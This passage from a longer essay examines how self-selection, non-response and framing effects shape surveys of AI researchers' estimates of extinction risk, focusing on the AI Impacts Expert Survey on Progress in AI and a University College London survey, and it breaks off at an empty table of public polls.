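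Cavari and Freedman's finding also suggests that people with strong views on either side might be more likely to reply. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 100 would answer 50%, 800 would answer 5% and 100 would answer zero, and that those at both extremes reply three times as often as those in the middle. The median stays at 5%, but the mean rises from 9% to 13.6%. The sceptics' extra replies can't offset those of the worried researchers because no answer can be lower than zero. When most answers are close to zero, selection for strong opinions can therefore raise the mean even if it favours neither side.

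Survey researchers often try to correct for non-response by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and sex. This works only if people who reply resemble people in the same category who don't. The National Research Council gives volunteering as a counterexample. Americans who volunteer also answer surveys more often, so surveys overstate how common volunteering is, even within demographic groups. Weighting a survey of AI researchers by country or seniority would likewise leave a bias if worried researchers replied more often than others of the same seniority in the same country.

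### Working backwards from a published result

Nobody knows how the people who didn't reply would have answered, so a reader can only assume a difference in reply rates and see how much it would change the result. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in a 2024 exchange about Grace and colleagues' survey of conference authors. A critic had argued that the survey's 15% response rate made it a poor guide to researchers' views, because those unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened it. The critic noted that some leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%.

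About 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. Christiano estimated that the true share would be about 20% if concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others.

In this example, about 18% of everyone invited is concerned. A 40% share among respondents means 2 concerned respondents for every 3 unconcerned ones. If concerned researchers reply three times as often, this ratio is three times the ratio among everyone invited. Dividing by three gives 2 concerned researchers for every 9 unconcerned ones, or 2 in 11. Other assumptions give the following results.

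| Reply rate of concerned researchers, relative to the others | True share who give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 18% |
| 2 times as high | 25% |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% |
| The same | 40% |
| Two-thirds as high | 50% |

The median would change as well. If concerned researchers replied three times as often as others, the true median would be about 37% of the way up the replies, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway.

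Christiano thought a factor of three was implausibly high, and would have been surprised even by a factor of two. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so people couldn't easily use their views about extinction to decide whether to reply. Reply rates differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 between groups such as academics and industry researchers. Christiano took that as a reasonable guess for the difference between people with different views about risk too, which would put the true share between about 30% and 50%.

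Christiano also appealed to the piranha problem from statistics. If views about AI risk could double someone's chance of answering a general survey about AI, many other loosely related attitudes should have effects just as large. But a single decision can't have many large, independent causes, because they would swamp one another.

The topic experiments support Christiano on the factor of three. Naming their own sport didn't quite double the reply rate among tournament bowlers, and here the invitation hadn't named the risk at all. The estimate of 1.5 is weaker, because it assumes that opinions affect replies about as much as job type or seniority does, and nobody had measured that. The critic also pointed out that people who remembered the earlier versions of the survey might be more likely to reply. Press coverage had focused on the extinction question, so some invitees may have guessed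 what was coming. Christiano doubted that this would clearly favour either side. (Grace and colleagues' own checks for bias come up in the next section.)

Surveys that name existential risk in the invitation are less protected against self-selection, and a twofold effect seems possible for them. Moderate effects at several stages also multiply. Suppose that 10% of a large group are worried about a risk, and that worried people are twice as likely to enter the field, twice as likely to be on the survey's list if they do, and twice as likely to reply. The odds of being worried rise from 1:9 in the group to 8:9 among respondents, so 47% of respondents are worried. If worried people were instead half as likely to be on the list, the share would be 18%. Checking only reply rates could miss most of this effect.

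### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but self-selection doesn't. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Meng's formula for the error in a sample mean, before any weighting, is

error = *c* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *c* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. The fraction of the population in the sample is *f*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the population's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. In a random sample, *c* is close to zero because chance alone decides who is included. When people select themselves, *c* can stay well away from zero no matter how many of them reply.

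In the example of the 1,000 researchers, *f* is 0.14, *σ* is 7.6 percentage points and *c* is about 0.23. The formula gives the same error as before, 4.3 points. A random sample of only three researchers would typically estimate the mean about as accurately as the 140 self-selected replies.

Inviting more researchers in the same proportions wouldn't correct the bias. If the survey invited 100,000, it would get 14,000 replies, and their mean would still be 9.1%. The usual 95% confidence interval would narrow from about 7.6% to 10.7% with 140 replies to about 9.0% to 9.3% with 14,000. This would make the result look more trustworthy, although neither interval includes the true mean of 4.8%.

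In a large population, even a tiny correlation between responding and holding a view can make a survey much less accurate. Meng estimated that in polls before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, an estimate of Trump's support from 2.3 million replies, about 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

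In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook was getting about 250,000 replies a week from American adults. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared its results with official records of Covid vaccination. By late May, the survey overestimated the share of adults who had received at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, which had only about 1,000 replies a week but recruited people more carefully, came much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that an estimate from 250,000 people could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10. They could measure the error because health authorities had counted the vaccinations, but no comparable record exists of what AI researchers believe about extinction.

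## The case for asking a whole research field

The organisers of a narrow survey choose which teams or guests to invite, and their choice can affect the result. A survey of a whole research field uses a published rule, such as inviting everyone who published at certain conferences last year. The rule may be poor, but anyone can check it, dispute it and apply it again a few years later. It also produces a list of names, so the organisers can look up the people who didn't reply and compare them with those who did.

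A wide sample can also test some people's claim that only a small, committed minority of AI researchers takes the risk of extinction seriously. Polling only that minority won't show whether other researchers agree. If a survey invites the whole field and most respondents give extinction a substantial probability, either the claim is wrong or the minority was much more likely to reply.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

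The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

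The organisers tried to attract people with no special interest in AI risk. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In a pilot, they offered about 1,000 people $50 and another 1,000 nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone, a generous payment for a survey they expected to take about 16 minutes. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

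To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that someone would eventually build such machines, then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

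| Outcome in the 2023 round | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad long-run effects, assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment; no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment; no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
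| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about loss of control covers fewer catastrophes than the one above it but has a higher median answer. This is one of several inconsistencies between wordings discussed in the next section.

Most of these researchers were optimistic on balance, and as a group they did not resemble campaigners. On the long-run question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

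The 2022 round went to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied (17%). The 2016 round included the long-run question but none of the three about extinction. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three rounds, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for extremely good outcomes was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later rounds. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

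A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, makes the 5% figure look less stable. It drew on a similar list of authors at NeurIPS and ICML and had a slightly higher response rate, with 524 of the 2,652 people invited taking part (20%). Their median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, less than half the usual figure.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in June 2026 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon", so the newest published answers at that point were from October 2023.

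### The response rate

The most common complaint about the survey is that 85% of the people invited didn't reply. AI Impacts answers that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but it predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defence of the organisers' competence, but it doesn't show that their respondents are typical.

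Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey can barely narrow down the field's opinion. On the long-run question, about 1,030 people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if nobody else on the list would have done so, to 91%, if everyone else would have. Even the lower figure is informative, because it represents more than a thousand published AI researchers.

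The 5% median is also fairly sensitive to who replied. On the same question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 42% gave less. If people in the larger group were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as people in the smaller one, the field's true median is below 5%. Christiano's guess of a 1.5-fold difference would put it slightly below 5% if the more worried were likelier to reply, or raise it if the less worried were. A true median of 3% or 4% would hardly change the picture of the profession, but "at least 5%" is less secure than the agreement between four questions suggests. All four went to the same set of respondents, so they would agree even if that set were biased.

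A related complaint is that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts replies that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, although only 655 answered the one with a 100-year deadline. Assigning the versions at random adds chance error, roughly four percentage points either way on the 41% in the table's last row, but no bias.

The complaint applies more strongly to the 2022 round. Only 149 people answered that year's general extinction question, 162 answered the one about loss of control, and 27% of participants didn't finish the survey. Journalists and campaigners who quoted the extinction figures were relying on quite small groups.

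### Objections to the questions and the list

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the 2023 results, collected objections from researchers invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

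He is right about the long-run question. It assumes that such machines will exist, so even someone who thinks they are impossible has to say how badly they would turn out, and a reader may take the answer as a forecast. But the three extinction questions don't make this assumption, and their medians are no lower. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

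Dietterich's refusal may matter more than his argument, because a survey loses information whenever a sceptic reads the questions and leaves. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them (15%) left without answering anything. If all 492 shared Dietterich's objection and would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5%, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, just enough to pull the median under 5%. This is close to the worst case, because people could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, extinction came up only on the third, and many who left were presumably just busy.

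Others may have refused without opening the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two wanted to prevent harms they expected from such research, like long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. AI Impacts suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents could have motives of this kind, though it doubts the figure is that high. If that 10% would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, 53% of the field would give at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. However, 12 volunteers are very little evidence about 15,000 people.

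Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The question about loss of control loosely specifies a cause, and it drew the highest answers of the four, so more detail about the mechanism might not have lowered the numbers.

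Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the list for leaving out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics that she called the top venues for that subject. The organisers had widened the list from two venues to six and found similar opinions in the added ones, but none of those is an ethics conference, so the omission is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what AI ethicists believe. Its effect on the overall median depends on how many people were left out, but is small. If the missing conferences had added 1,000 people to the list, and those people had replied at the usual rate and all answered below 5%, the share of respondents giving at least 5% would have fallen only from 58% to 55%.

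Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. The organisers found that authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but 59% of those who did respond gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as everyone else. The only group that stood out was people with 20 or more years in their current field, among whom the share was 48%.

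### The organisers' affiliations

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk. Some researchers told Scientific American that this might have influenced how the questions were framed. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for such work is easy to find, and that, to reduce bias, it spent much of the survey's funding on paying respondents. Even so, it could still have an honest blind spot in its choice of questions. It is more reassuring that Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so people with other sympathies can redo the analysis.

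The affiliations could also affect who replies. Someone who recognises the name AI Impacts can guess that the survey will ask about extinction, even if the invitation doesn't mention it. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with no logo. Before reminders, every version had a response rate of 8% or 9%. Grace says that this wasn't a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation also varied.

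Even a careful comparison of response rates wouldn't rule out bias from a survey's logo. A logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics would change the answers but not the response rate. A better test would compare the median answers of people who had seen different logos.

### What the organisers' checks can show

The check on people dropping out is the most convincing. It found that 95% of participants finished, which suggests that researchers who dislike the subject were not abandoning the survey in large numbers. AI Impacts also considers a pessimistic case where the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

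Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Some groups were clearly less likely to take part.

| Group | Participation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
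| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Close to the average |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median for extinction of 10% among those with a first degree from Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

These differences roughly cancel or hardly matter. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their absence can't have raised the result by much. More replies from Asia would probably have raised the risk estimates. But the comparison covers only facts that Grace and colleagues could find online, and people who match on those can still disagree about extinction.

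As a closer proxy for opinion, the organisers asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as a particular interest. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, about 53% of the other respondents would still have done so. AI Impacts then looked only at people who had thought about it "very little" (for instance, they couldn't remember doing so) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

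AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, and a few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But the median is still 5% after excluding everyone with more than a passing interest in the subject, so the headline figure isn't the result of too many committed people answering the survey.

Leaving out the enthusiasts can't replace the people who refused to take part, such as Dietterich, a sceptic who has thought about the subject a good deal. The check also can't rule out a milder kind of selection, in which people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI are a little more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future, even if they have never thought about extinction. And it addresses only the median. Respondents who had thought about the matter "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, so an excess of them would raise the mean and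 the share of answers at 10% or more.

The evidence that self-selection isn't driving the result comes from people who had barely considered the question before they were paid to answer it. If their answers are non-attitudes, made up on the spot, the 5% may show only that 5% is a natural answer to a survey question about something bad and unlikely.

The survey is still a fairly good test of the claim about a committed minority. Fewer researchers may take the risk seriously than the published shares imply, but only a large difference in reply rates could make a fringe view account for 58% of responses. If the true share were 20%, people who gave at least 5% would have to have been about five and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, and an invitation that doesn't mention risk could hardly produce that difference. Similarly, in a 2022 survey of researchers at computational linguistics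 conferences, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. However, only 327 people took part, about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to describe.

### The University College London survey

A larger survey seems at first to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected responses in June and July 2024. They started with 43,325 papers from the artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. These papers had 165,226 authors, of whom they invited 99,516 at random. They analysed 4,260 responses.

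This list is much wider than that of Grace and colleagues. It includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, whether or not a leading conference had accepted their work. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

The response rate depends on what counts as a response. O’Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, counting all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished it (5.3% of the people invited). The team analysed answers only from people who finished and also ticked a consent box, which lowers the rate to 4.3%. AI Impacts uses the 4.3% figure, rounded to 4%, when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own, which had a 15% response rate.

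That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question and leaves out email addresses that didn't work. If both rates are calculated as the number of people who finished divided by the number of addresses emailed, they are about 13% and 5%. The AI Impacts rate is still about two and a half times as high, and the payment probably explains much of that.

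The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 free-text answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%, or about 126 people. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that the prominence of existential risk in media and policy doesn't reflect their priorities.

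The figure depends partly on how answers were sorted. "Alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will serve human interests and stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. An answer from someone who fears extinction because nobody can control advanced AI might have been placed in any of the three. Since an answer could belong to up to three categories, the percentages can't simply be added, but a broader definition would still give a small minority, between 4% and 8.4%.

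### Greatest worries and probabilities

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that, because naming one worry doesn't show how large the others are. If every researcher in a field put extinction from AI at 5% and mass unemployment at 60%, they might all name unemployment as their greatest worry. The share naming existential risk would then be zero, even though the median probability of extinction was 5%. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% might call it their greatest worry because the loss would be so large.

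Grace and colleagues' survey shows both patterns in one sample. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern alone. The researchers whose answers gave the 5% median would probably have listed much the same greatest worries as those on the University College London list.

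Other results from the two surveys are also compatible. In the London survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% said the risks are greater. Grace and colleagues' respondents were also optimistic, but nearly half of the optimists saw at least a 5% chance of disaster.

The dispute about a committed minority therefore depends on what the minority is supposed to believe. The London survey supports the claim that few AI researchers regard extinction as the main problem with AI. It doesn't test the claim that few of them think extinction has a chance worth mentioning, and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI is evidence against that claim. A legislator would want to know about both, because the first bears on what researchers would like governments to work on and the second on whether a catastrophe would surprise them.

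O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if building a technology gave them privileged access to the future. They also think that a forecast hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion within a field, and that a question about extinction keeps respondents from describing the risk in other ways. They draw on sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. According to their centre's summary, the value of the answers lies in what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, "not in their predictive power".

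The point about privileged access is a good one when the answers serve as evidence about the risk, but it has less force when the aim is to describe what researchers believe. The complaint about hidden uncertainty is weaker. Respondents to the long-run question spread their probabilities over five outcomes, and 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst, which shows their uncertainty fairly clearly. An open question about one worry records less uncertainty, but it lets people raise subjects that the organisers hadn't thought of, such as hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%).

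Another, simpler objection came from Dietterich, who told Scientific American he doubted that most people answering such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. Respondents don't have to justify their numbers. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk properly. AI Impacts accepts that careful analysis would be better where it exists, but points out that governments have to act on some guess in the meantime, and that an official's unstated guess may be worse than the stated guesses of 2,778 researchers.

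### A majority for slowing down?

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. Grace and colleagues provide a rough baseline. In October 2023 they asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Among respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

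A move from 35% to a majority in three years would be a large change, but a believable one given how fast AI has advanced. However, the headline figure comes without a sampling frame or a response rate, so it can't be treated as a trend. Even if opinion hadn't changed since 2023, a survey would find a majority for slowing down if people who favoured it were about 1.9 times as likely to reply as everyone else. A difference that large is unlikely with a vague invitation to a fixed list of authors, but quite possible if the invitation announced a survey about catastrophic risk or reached people through groups that campaign on the subject.

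Respondents to the 2023 question had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to worry about a rival company or country pulling ahead. Without that assumption, slowing down should be less attractive, so a majority in favour would be more striking than the comparison with 35% suggests.

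## Do people in wide samples hold stable views?

The 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues would mean less if many respondents had made up their answers on the spot. Political scientists have studied such answers since the 1960s, mostly by asking people about government policy. Their work gives some idea of what to expect when researchers ask for the probability of human extinction.

### Answers from people with no opinion

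Philip Converse made the idea of non-attitudes famous in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

One question, put to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Their 1960 answers correlated about as strongly with their 1956 answers as with their 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation with 1958 should have been stronger. Converse concluded that a small group had fixed opinions and a much larger group answered as if at random. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions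 and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. The observed share on a typical question was 13/20, which gives *s* = 30%, so on this simple model 70% of people had no real opinion on such a question.

Overall survey results can stay the same even when individuals change their answers. If 1,000 people flip a coin twice, about 500 get heads each time, but about half of the 1,000 get a different result the second time. The median in the AI researchers' survey was unchanged across three rounds, but each round went to a new list of recent authors, so this doesn't show that any particular researcher would give the same number twice.

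Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce Converse's pattern even among people with real opinions. After allowing for this kind of error, he found that people's underlying views were fairly stable. His objection applies well to probability estimates. Someone might have a settled sense that extinction from AI is unlikely but not absurd, and report it as 2% on Monday and 10% on Friday. Such answers are noisy but still contain information.

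In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that most people have a mixture of half-formed and often conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer survey questions by averaging whichever thoughts come to mind first. The previous question or the morning's news can change which thoughts come to mind. Someone asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction might remember a film about killer robots or a chatbot's silly mistake, and would sincerely give a different number in each case.

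Some people will give opinions about things that don't exist. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith found similar behaviour among a smaller share of the British public in *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010). People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith argue that respondents guessed what the question must be about and answered that, rather than answering at random. AI researchers could do the same, because they may feel they ought to have a view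 about the future of AI.

Bishop's experiment suggests a simple way to reduce non-attitudes, which is to let people say that they have no opinion. But the people who still give an opinion are then self-selected. If people worried about AI are more likely to have a considered view, they will be overrepresented in that group.

### Why small probabilities are especially vulnerable

People without an opinion often choose 50% when a survey asks for a probability. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of them use "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of "I don't know", not to mean that an event is as likely as not. They found more such answers when people had to come up with a number themselves than when people marked one on a visible scale.

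This habit does little harm if the answer really is near 50%, but it can ruin an estimate of a rare event. Suppose 900 people believe that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, and another 100 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is

(900 × 0.1% + 100 × 50%) / 1,000 = 5.09%,

about 51 times what anyone with an opinion believes. The median is still 0.1%.

Errors in the other direction do little to offset this, because no one can answer below zero. If someone believes the risk is 0.1%, an answer of 50% is 49.9 points too high, while an answer of zero is only 0.1 points too low. It would take 499 such answers of zero to offset one answer of 50%. The distortion shrinks as the belief gets closer to 50%.

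| Belief of the 900 people with an opinion | Mean of all 1,000 answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 40% | 41% | 40% |

The first two groups disagree by a factor of ten about the risk, but their means are almost the same. A mean of 5% or 6% is therefore very weak evidence of what people with an opinion think.

In *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (2000), Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues analysed a national survey that asked American teenagers to estimate a probability whose true value is known, their chance of dying within a year. Their average estimate was nearly 20%, whereas the true figure was below 0.1%. Many answered 50%.

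Medians protect well against this error, but not completely. In the example, everyone with an opinion agrees, but real opinions are spread out, so a cluster of answers at 50% also raises the median. If a fifth of a sample wrote 50% for "don't know", and the overall median was below 50%, the median of the other respondents would be at the 40th percentile of all the answers. Medians don't protect against an error that most people share. If everyone who believed 0.1% wrote 1% because they were thinking in whole numbers, the median would be ten times too high.

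### Percentages and odds

A survey attached to the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that such a shared error could be very large. The organisers asked educated members of the public for the chance of human extinction in two ways. One group answered with a percentage. The other first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower, a difference that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

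The two groups differed in both the examples and the answer format, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages used for moderate chances, as in elections, and odds used for tiny ones, as in lotteries. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, though they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" could then pick very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed separating the two explanations with a follow-up in which some people would see rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others would see common events as odds (1 in 6 for a roll of a die).

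In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace doubts that the result undermines the survey of AI researchers. She points out that the effect is extreme and that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. She adds that it may not hold for people with a lot of quantitative training, and that even if it did, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. The last point is a good one, because someone who has just read about lightning may have no better reason for picking a number near 1 in 300,000 than someone else has for picking 5%.

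Grace also argues that a researcher who believed the probability was 0.0001%, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is convincing for people who have a tiny probability in mind, but it doesn't address those who have no number in mind and choose 5% because it sounds suitably small, as the theory of non-attitudes predicts.

Her final argument is that if the tiny answers were people's real beliefs, those who had thought more about AI should give lower numbers, because they have had time to compare extinction with other rare events. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is some evidence that the tiny answers aren't real beliefs, but people who already worry about AI are likely to think about it more, which could hide any drop in estimates that comes from thinking about it.

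An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the specialists already had considered views, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers support this, since their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, even though they were answering in percentages. But a critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, because the effect on the public is nearly a millionfold. Even a hundredth of that effect would change an estimate by a factor of almost 10,000.

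### Whether AI researchers are steadier

AI researchers' forecasts also seem to depend on wording, even though they use probabilities in their work. In Grace and colleagues' survey, some questions asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others asked the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

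| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they note two other differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little, because the dates for a 10% chance also differ (2027 and 2037), and a disruption would have to come very soon to account for that. The other difference is that respondents forecasting the automation of all occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This fits Zaller's account, because people who have just thought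 of a job that is hard to automate are likely to give a later date.

The form of the answer also affected forecasts, which shows that respondents' quantitative training didn't make them immune to framing effects. Some respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers implied 17 years. Others gave the probability that machines would be able to do so by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The second format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

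The answers about extinction look steadier. The median was higher for the version about losing control of AI, but because most people choose round numbers, a small difference in answers can explain this. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% on the one about control, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly five points. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so there may be a small real effect, perhaps because naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

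All these versions asked for a percentage, so they share whatever error that format introduces. AI Impacts tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which is a good way to find misunderstandings. To check whether 5% is a considered estimate or just a number that sounds small, the organisers could have a random half of respondents answer in odds.

Narrow samples have these problems too, since many of the specialists surveyed by Bensinger and by Clarke and colleagues doubted their own numbers. People who study a risk may have firm views about the arguments but still be unsure what probability to give.

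### Polls of the public

Pollsters ask the public very different questions about AI and extinction. Rethink Priorities asked British adults what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and gave them three blank spaces for their answers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes from a list of eleven. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll for the magazine The Argument about whether extinction from AI is likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Public First poll for Politico in which people graded the risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned people are.

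| Poll | When | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
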